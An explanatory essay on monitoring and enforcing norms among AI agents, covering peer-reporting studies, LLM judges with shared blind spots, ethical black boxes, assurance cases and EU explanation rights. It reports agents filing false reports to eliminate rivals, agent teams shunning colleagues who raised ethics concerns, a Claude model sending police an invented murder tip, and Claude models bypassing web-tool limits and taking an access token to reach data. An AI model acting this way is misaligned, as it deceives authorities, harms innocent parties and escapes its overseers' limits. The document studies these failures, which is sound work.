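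Fines are difficult to collect from an agent that can disappear. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and Kash (2016) therefore propose using the fees for using the system to pay agents to monitor one another, so that these payments do not depend on fines.

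## Judging other agents and enforcing shared norms

If a market pays its members to monitor one another, they must be able to recognise wrongdoing. *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that an agent can use both to choose its own actions and to judge those of another agent.

### How one agent judges another

The procedure has four steps:

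1. The agent forms beliefs about the situation and identifies its desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which would satisfy a desire.
3. It uses its values and moral rules to work out which actions are moral. For example, giving money away might count as generous, and a rule might make generosity to the poor moral.
4. It checks the actions against several ethical principles, which it ranks in order of preference, and chooses the action that does best under that ranking.

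In the researchers' example, Robin Hood believes that Paul is the only poor person around. He wants to steal from the rich and to court Marian, and his moral rules forbid neither. His first principle is to do something both moral and desired, his second is to do something moral but not desired, and his third is to do something desired but not moral, as long as it has no immoral consequences. His three lower principles make no difference here.

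| Action | Moral and desired | Moral, not desired | Desired, not moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give money to Paul | No | Yes | No |
| Steal from Prince John | No | No | Yes |
| Court Marian | No | No | Yes |
| Give money to Peter | No | No | No |

Nothing satisfies the top principle, so Robin gives money to Paul.

Robin then learns that Little John has given money to Peter. Robin would not have done this, so he judges Little John unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin repeats the procedure with Little John's beliefs but his own ethics, he finds that giving to Peter is the best action and judges Little John ethical.

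Cointe and colleagues call the original verdict a blind judgment, because Robin knew only what Little John had done. The revised verdict is partially informed. A partially informed judge can also use the other agent's moral rules instead of its beliefs, as when someone judges a physician by the medical code. A fully informed judge uses all of the other agent's beliefs and moral rules, and so checks whether that agent followed its own ethics.

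Using Little John's beliefs to judge him excuses an honest mistake, but it would also excuse a careless one. If he could easily have found out that Peter was rich, it would be fairer to ask, as Mason does, what a reasonable agent in his position would have believed. The procedure also doesn't specify how the judge learns the other agent's beliefs. In an online market, the judge might have to ask, and a pharmacy's agent that had sold expired insulin could claim it thought the insulin was fresh.

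Robin is also a strict judge, since he condemns any action he would not have ranked first. He would have called Little John unethical for doing nothing. This matters if judgments have consequences, as in *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, where agents use their judgments to build an image of another agent's ethics, which then guides their cooperation. An honest trader could lose business because its judges had different beliefs.

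### Reports and false accusations

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied a harsher sanction. Their agents, which ran on language models, could report one another for breaking the rules and get the offender removed. There were three simulated environments, each lasting 15 rounds:

- Marketing agents promote products on social media, and simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, forbid deceptive claims.
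- Chatbots compete in pairs to give the better answer to a request, under rules adapted from OpenAI's policies.
- Fishing agents share a lake and can destroy its stock by taking too much. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, require sustainable fishing and honesty about catches.

Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers prompted some of the bad agents to win at all costs, and also encouraged some of these agents to abuse the reporting system. Other bad agents ran a model trained on bad advice and insecure code. This training was unrelated to the simulations, but these agents broke the rules much more often than agents trained on good advice and secure code.

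An agent reports another by naming it and giving a reason. In the simplest system, any report removes the target, which earns nothing from then on. Bad agents used this to get rid of competitors. One reported a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In the social media and chatbot simulations, reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones when the bad agents were those with the unrelated training. Reporting worked better in the lake simulation, where most reports were accurate, because even a selfish agent has a reason to report others for overfishing. But when the bad agents were prompted to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

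Ye and Steinhardt then tried four safeguards:

- In Checked, a small language model reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's actions over the past three rounds. It answers 0 for no violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 1 for a clear violation. Only a 1 removes the target.
- Backfire adds a penalty, which is that the reporter is out if the model rejects the report.
- In RepVote, every agent has a reputation. The model checks a target only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3.
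- EscRepVote works in the same way, but each false report costs an agent more reputation than the last.

Under RepVote, an agent with *v* valid reports and *f* false ones has a reputation of (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*). A newcomer starts at 2/3, just enough for its report alone to trigger a check. Under EscRepVote, the reputation is (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3*f*(*f* + 1)/2). After two false reports, a newcomer needs 4 valid reports to get back to 2/3 under RepVote and 18 under EscRepVote. If an agent files 300 reports and never falls below 2/3, up to 100 of them could be false under RepVote, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

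The table gives results for the bad agents with unrelated training ("trained") and for those whose prompts explicitly told them to abuse reports ("told"). The score compares how quickly each system removes violators with how quickly it removes innocent agents. Removing agents at random would score 1, and higher scores are better.

| System | Social media, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Social media, told | Chatbots, told | Fishing, told |
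|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire does best against large numbers of false reports, because each one can expose the agent that filed it. But it also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and in one case it did worse than chance. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, so it is the safer choice when neither is known in advance. However, it never removes an agent for lying in a report, so a false accuser that obeys every other rule can stay. If that agent could rejoin under a new name, its reputation would return to 2/3.

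The study kept bad agents at half of the population, so it did not test what happens when they are a large majority. A majority could not vote an innocent agent out under EscRepVote, because the model still has to confirm the violation. But two agents whose reputations have fallen to 1/3 can trigger a check by reporting the same target, and every check risks a mistake. If the model wrongly condemned innocent agents in 5% of checks, an agent that went through 20 checks would have a 64% chance of removal. Failed checks would lower the accusers' reputations, but a large group could trigger more checks before its reputation ran out.

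Peer reporting also fails if nobody reports. In early trials, Ye and Steinhardt's chatbots rarely considered reporting, so the researchers added a reminder to the chatbots' instructions. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, similarly found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had received a downvote. Leaked credentials and discussions of cyberattacks stayed up. Agents ignored advice such as "upvote good posts" until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist they regularly followed. A platform that relies on reports would probably have to make reporting an explicit step too.

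Earlier evidence from Moltbook was more encouraging. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts containing instructions attracted a higher proportion of warnings than other posts. But they identified warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", and had no evidence of whether the warnings stopped any agent from following the instructions.

### Language models as judges

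Ye and Steinhardt used another language model, GPT-5 mini, to decide which agents had really broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, but it missed 20% to 24% of the violators that the other judge found.

For some violations, models agree with human raters almost as often as the raters agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the rates were 86.7% and 88.9%. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found strong agreement between models and people on concrete questions about coding agents, such as which files they had read. The models had more trouble judging whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track everything it did across long logs. The same difficulty would arise in a market if a fraud were made up of many ordinary-looking messages.

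High agreement can also be misleading when violations are rare. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) compared human verdicts with those of a committee of three models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The verdicts matched on 24 of 30 runs from one benchmark, but the committee flagged only one of the five runs in which people had found violations. A judge that never reported a violation would have agreed with people on 25 runs.

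Adding judges helps less if they share blind spots with each other or with the agents they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of violations. A majority vote misses about 10% if their mistakes are independent, but still misses 20% if they all miss the same violations. In the second case, their unanimity also makes the verdict look more certain than it is.

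Changing the type of automated judge may not prevent shared mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made mistakes in the same places. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looks for shared mistakes by counting the contradictions that models have in common, but this method misses consistent errors because they produce no contradictions. People therefore need to check a random sample of the cases that the judges passed, as well as the ones they flagged.

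### When every agent conforms

In a large group, at least one agent will usually break a norm. If 100 agents each conform independently with probability 0.99, the chance that all conform is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, each agent would have to conform with probability 0.9999.

Agents that run the same model may not fail independently. In the extreme case, 100 such agents all conform 99% of the time and all break the norm the other 1%. Full conformance is then much more common than if they failed independently, but the failures are worse. If one pharmacy's agent lies about its stock, it inconveniences a few buyers, but a hundred lying at once could leave a city short of insulin.

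A group can also do harm when every member follows its rules. Suppose 20 agents fish in Ye and Steinhardt's lake, which starts with 3,000 fish, and a rule lets each agent take 20 fish a round, less than 1% of the initial stock. If *x* fish are left after a round's fishing, they produce 0.3*x*(1 − *x*/3,000) more. The stock therefore regrows by at most 225 fish a round, while the agents take 400. After six rounds about 1,700 fish are left, and in the thirteenth round the agents take the last of them. A monitor that checked each agent's catch would find no violations.

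A limit of 11 fish each would protect the lake, because 20 agents would take only 220. But if ten more agents joined, the 30 agents would take 330 and the stock would run out again. In an open system, the rule therefore has to limit the total catch, and someone has to monitor the lake as well as the agents.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the example of a cyberattack on an unfamiliar target to show how harmless contributions can add up. Explaining the target's architecture, interpreting its logs and adapting existing code can each be permissible, but together they may make the attack feasible.

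Dividing a job among agents can make it harder for any of them to notice that the job as a whole is wrong. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running the same model. One task was to increase a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. People rated a sample of the consulting proposals without knowing their source, and their average ethics score was 0.38 out of 1 for the teams and 0.72 for the single agents.

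Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did their work without considering the ethics of the proposal. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. With Opus 4.5, the gap between teams and single agents nearly closed on the consulting tasks and on a task about treating sepsis, but not on one about recommending news. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Some teams behave worse than their members would alone, and testing the members individually can't establish which teams do.

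### Bad norms and rival standards

The agents that stopped emailing their critics were in effect sanctioning them for raising ethical concerns. Sanctions strengthen whatever norm a group has, including a bad one. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish both cheats and agents that failed to punish them. When the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those that punished cheating. The prompts were extreme, but the runs show that the power to punish does not by itself favour honesty.

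Agents can also pick up a bad norm when no punishment enforces it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured its own group after seeing other members do so, and favoured outsiders after seeing members favour them. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity to outsiders but mostly did not copy favouritism towards its own group.

An agent accused under a bad norm needs a way to challenge the norm as well as the accusation, but Ye and Steinhardt's systems provide no way to do either. The small model considers only whether the target broke the rules, and removal is permanent. A courier's agent that broke a rule to get insulin to a patient in time would have no chance to explain why. Ye and Steinhardt suggest studying temporary suspension and other milder penalties, which would make mistakes less harmful but also weaken the deterrent.

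Agents with different ethics can each be right by their own standards. Suppose Prince John's moral rules and principles favour taxing the poor. Robin judges the tax unethical in a blind judgment, which uses Robin's own ethics, but ethical in a fully informed judgment, which uses John's. Cointe and colleagues treat every verdict as relative to the beliefs and ethics behind it, so the two verdicts don't contradict each other, but Robin still has to decide how to treat John.

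Robin's own verdict may be a good enough reason not to trade with John. Expelling John from a shared market requires a stronger reason, such as his breach of a norm that both of them accepted when they joined. Boissier and colleagues want agents to be able to build a collective ethics for this purpose, judge one another by it, and weigh it against their own. Such an agreement can settle disputes between members, but the poor who pay John's tax may not be among those who agreed to it.

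## Records, assurance arguments and legal duties to explain

Expelling a trader from a market fairly requires a record of what the trader did. People also need records to investigate an accident, to argue that a system is fit for use, and to answer someone who has a legal right to an explanation.

### The ethical black box

Dennis and Fisher distinguish between reading a robot's rules in its design documents, getting an explanation from the robot after a decision, and reconstructing the decision after something has gone wrong. Reconstruction requires a recorder, like the flight data recorders that larger aircraft have carried since 1958. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. Charisi and colleagues consider it crucial that the black box store the internal states of the robot's ethical governor, because these would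 show an investigator why the robot made a wrong decision.

Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, published a draft open standard for the device. The recorder keeps three types of record:

- One record identifies the robot and its manufacturer, and gives the name and contact details of a person responsible for it.
- One gives the number of stored records and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.
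- All the others hold data from the robot, such as wheel movements, sensor readings, camera pictures, sound, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions.

By default, the recorder stores movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds. It might store a camera picture every 10 seconds, and it stores commands whenever a user gives them. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use the data to answer "Why did you just do that?", but acknowledge that this would break the one-way rule.

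When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest data. At the rates above, it writes 36 records a minute, so the 400 records in one of the draft's examples would cover only about 11 minutes.

### Rebuilding a decision

Suppose a patient refuses her heart medicine twice and collapses at one o'clock. The investigator finds these records:

| Time | Record |
|---|---|
| 10:00:04 | The robot offers the medicine |
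| 10:00:09 | Sound clip, which the robot classes as a refusal |
| 10:00:10 | Decision: wait. Reason: no harm expected for 12 hours |
| 11:00:10 | The robot reminds the patient |
| 11:00:15 | Sound clip, which the robot classes as a refusal |
| 11:00:16 | Decision: wait. Reason: no harm expected for 12 hours |
| 13:00:00 | Camera picture of the patient on the floor |

The sound clips show that the robot heard her correctly. The prescription gives two hours, not twelve, so someone probably typed the wrong figure. To check whether this caused the delay, the investigator can run the robot's program again on the same data with the correct figure. If it now tells the nurse at eleven, the wrong figure caused the delay.

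Without the stated reason, the records would show only that the robot waited, and a badly written rule could also have caused that. Yet the draft makes the reason optional, along with every other field about what the robot sensed, did or decided, so a recorder could satisfy this part of the draft by storing little more than the time.

An investigator can also check a stated reason against the other data. In one of the draft's examples, a robot turns left, and the stated reason is "obstacle detected". Two of the robot's eight infrared sensors have higher readings than the rest, and its wheels are turning in opposite directions, which fits a left turn away from something on the right.

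Timestamps need checking too. In another example, a user's "Run" command appears between records made about ten seconds after a "Halt" command, but has the same timestamp as the "Halt". This is presumably a copying mistake, but anyone who sorted the records by time would conclude that the user gave both commands at once.

Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a type that detects accidental damage but offers little protection against tampering, since someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum. A manufacturer facing a lawsuit might be tempted to do this. A digital signature, or a copy held by an independent party, would make undetected tampering much harder.

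For an agent built on a language model, the recorder would have to store all the text the model received, its exact version and settings, and every action the agent took through other software. Even then, a rerun may produce a different choice, so the investigator would have to run the model many times with the wrong figure and many times with the right one, then compare how often the agent told the nurse in each case.

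### Staged accidents

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes investigating accidents with social robots as rigorously as air and rail accidents. In its example, a neighbour finds a grandmother collapsed at home while her care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving. Her family want to know whether it caused the accident, or made things worse by failing to raise the alarm.

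Winfield's group planned to stage accidents like this one, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. Staging has an advantage over studying real accidents because the organisers know the cause and can check whether the investigators find it. Winfield and colleagues say that investigating without the recorder's data is "difficult, if not impossible". The organisers could test how much the data helps by giving one team the data and witness statements, and another team only the statements.

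Staged accidents are less informative about how people behave when they have something to lose. A volunteer playing a care home manager has no reason to hide that a robot was badly maintained, but a real manager might.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical machines in everyday use would need technical standards alongside accident investigation. One such standard is IEEE 7001, which an international association of engineers published in 2021. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

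| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A guide to how the system works, with examples of what it will do |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what the system would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user and the circumstances |

For investigators, the lower levels concern basic logging, and the higher ones require a recorder that also captures decisions and the reasons for them. A robot can reach a high level for one group and a low level for another. The standard does not set the level a given product must reach, so a care home could specify one in its contract with the manufacturer.

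The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour. A language model that produced a plausible answer whenever a patient pressed a "why" button would meet that definition only if the answer gave the real reason.

### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about the case, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty.

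Anthropic's records exposed the lie by showing that the page contained no description for anyone to match. They also showed that Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms, although it had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The model may have followed all its instructions while giving false evidence to the police.

Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October according to most accounts, or on 8 October according to its own. It published a report on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

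Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the incident only when Anthropic told them. They then found their own copy of the tip in the website's files, marked as spam and never forwarded. Nothing in that copy indicated that a machine had written it, and Anthropic's record could not show what happened to the tip after submission. Investigators needed both records to establish that the tip was false and that nobody had acted on it.

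The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions to reach data, or used link-shortening services to evade their web tool's limits. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried its database without paying the fee. Anthropic described the impact of the cases it had found as minimal and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

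Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report left out how many incidents Anthropic had found, how many transcripts it had reviewed and how often the behaviour occurred. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the false tip was a rare event or something the model did on every page with such a form. The review was also unfinished.

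The records also did not show why the model submitted the false tip. Anthropic thought that Claude was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but said that this view might change. The transcript is consistent with that explanation, but also with a model that will invent a witness whenever a form requires one. Anthropic could investigate by running the task many times on offline copies of the page, some marked as practice forms and others carrying a warning that false reports waste detectives' time. If the model submitted invented tips equally often on both, it was probably not taking the consequences into account. Neither explanation would justify the tip, because the police received a false statement in both cases.

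### What a search can miss

Records are of little use if nobody finds the important ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across this set in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that it contained another incident, from January.

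Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search would catch nearly all such incidents. A search that detected 70% of them would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24). The known incidents all came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of incident might have been harder to recognise. Because Claude was reviewing transcripts of Claude models, it may also have shared some of their blind spots.

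The January transcripts still existed in August, but a robot whose recorder held 11 minutes of data would have overwritten comparable records many times. To cover the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip, a robot working around the clock would need about 3.7 million records. An ordinary disk could hold that much, but the files would cover more than 1,700 hours, many of them spent in a patient's bedroom. A recorder could instead save only the minutes around each refusal or alarm, but it would then lose any incident that triggered neither.

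### Arguing that a system is acceptable

Records show what a system did, but before a care home starts using a robot, its managers need an argument about what the robot will do and whether that is acceptable. Safety engineers write such arguments, called assurance cases, for aircraft and other critical systems. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to ethics and illustrates it with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre.

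The main claim in these assurance arguments is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, will be ethically acceptable. It rests on claims based on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Justice connects the other three because it requires the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on autonomy to be shared fairly among the people affected. Transparency supports these claims, because people need information about the system to assess them.

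A case for the medicine robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patients benefit | Patients missed fewer doses in a six-month trial | The patients here resemble those in the trial |
| The risk of harm is tolerable | A proof that the robot tells the nurse whenever it calculates that harm is near | The robot recognises refusals, and its figures are right |
| Patients keep control of their treatment | Interviews, and recordings of what the robot did after each refusal | The robot recognises refusals |
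| Benefits and burdens are fairly shared | Results compared by age, language and disability | The robot recognises everyone's refusals equally well |

Laying out the argument this way lets a nurse or a patient's family challenge a particular step. They may accept the trial, for instance, but object that nobody interviewed patients with dementia. Checklists can help find missing claims. *Robot Accident Investigation* describes BS 8611, a British guide from 2016 that lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including commercial and environmental ones.

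### How doubt spreads

A single false assumption can weaken all four claims. Suppose a speech therapist discovers that the robot often fails to recognise refusals from patients whose speech is slurred after a stroke. The proof about telling the nurse is still valid, but it no longer shows that these patients are safe, because the robot misses many of their refusals. They also lose some control over their treatment and bear more of the risk than other patients. If the trial counted doses from the robot's own records, the evidence of benefit is also in doubt.

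Suppose, as a rough example, that the managers are 90% confident that the robot recognises refusals, and that the whole case fails if it doesn't. If the robot does recognise them, the managers are 95% confident in each of the four claims, independently of the others. Their confidence in the whole case should then be 0.90 × 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 73%. More testing of speech recognition could raise the 90% to 99%, and the total to about 81%. Raising one of the four claims from 95% to 99% would bring the total only to about 76%. The managers should therefore usually test shared assumptions first.

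Fixing a problem with one claim can also affect others. For example, the managers could have the robot call the nurse whenever it is unsure what a patient said. That would reduce the risk of harm, but patients with slurred speech would be interrupted more and have less privacy than other patients, so the claims about autonomy and fairness would need new evidence.

The most serious objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An ethics case could fail for the same reason, and "patients keep control" may be even easier to assert than "the fuel pipe will not leak". It would help to have a reviewer who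 is independent of the manufacturer and whose job is to look for reasons to reject the case.

AI companies have begun to use similar arguments. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. These cases are closest to the claim about harm in the ethics pattern. They concern a stage in a model's development, whereas an ethics case concerns a particular use. Even a sound argument that a model is safe to release would not show that a care home may use it to decide which resident waits for help. The home would need its own case, which could cite OpenAI's as evidence for one part.

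### What European law requires

Assurance cases are mostly for managers and regulators. In the European Union, people affected by some automated decisions have a legal right to an explanation.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

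In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found she was not creditworthy enough. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

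This resembles the tests that researchers use to check whether a stated reason is the real one. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation made up afterwards. If a language model rejected an applicant because of her age and the company told her that her income was too low, the company would not have met its duty, even if its explanation was clear.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, but the Court held that a company cannot simply refuse disclosure on that ground. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

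Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. If an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly and adversely affects someone, it must explain to that person the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. It covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, except those in critical infrastructure. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

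Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Commission's original proposal delayed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. A delay in that form does not change the date of Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But the delayed sections include Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until December 2027. Article 86 probably already applies, because the Act lists the relevant uses and lawmakers could have postponed the article by name, but a court may have to decide.

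| Rule | Who must explain | To whom | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | The person the automated decision concerns | An intelligible account of how it actually used the data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | A person the decision significantly and adversely affects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
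| IEEE 7001, if adopted | The system's builder or operator | Users, investigators and others | Whatever the chosen level requires |

The patient with the medicine robot may get little help from either law. If a nurse decides what to do after each alert, the decision is not solely automated. The patient might still have a claim if the nurse nearly always follows the robot, because the Court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. Annex III includes systems that prioritise emergency patients, but probably not a robot that reminds people to take their tablets. If the robot counts as a medical device, it may be high-risk under a different part of the Act, but Article 86 does not cover that part.

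Both rights also apply only to decisions about people, but agents can do harm in other ways. If Claude had sent its invented tip to a police force in Europe, neither right would have entitled the victim's family to an explanation from Anthropic.
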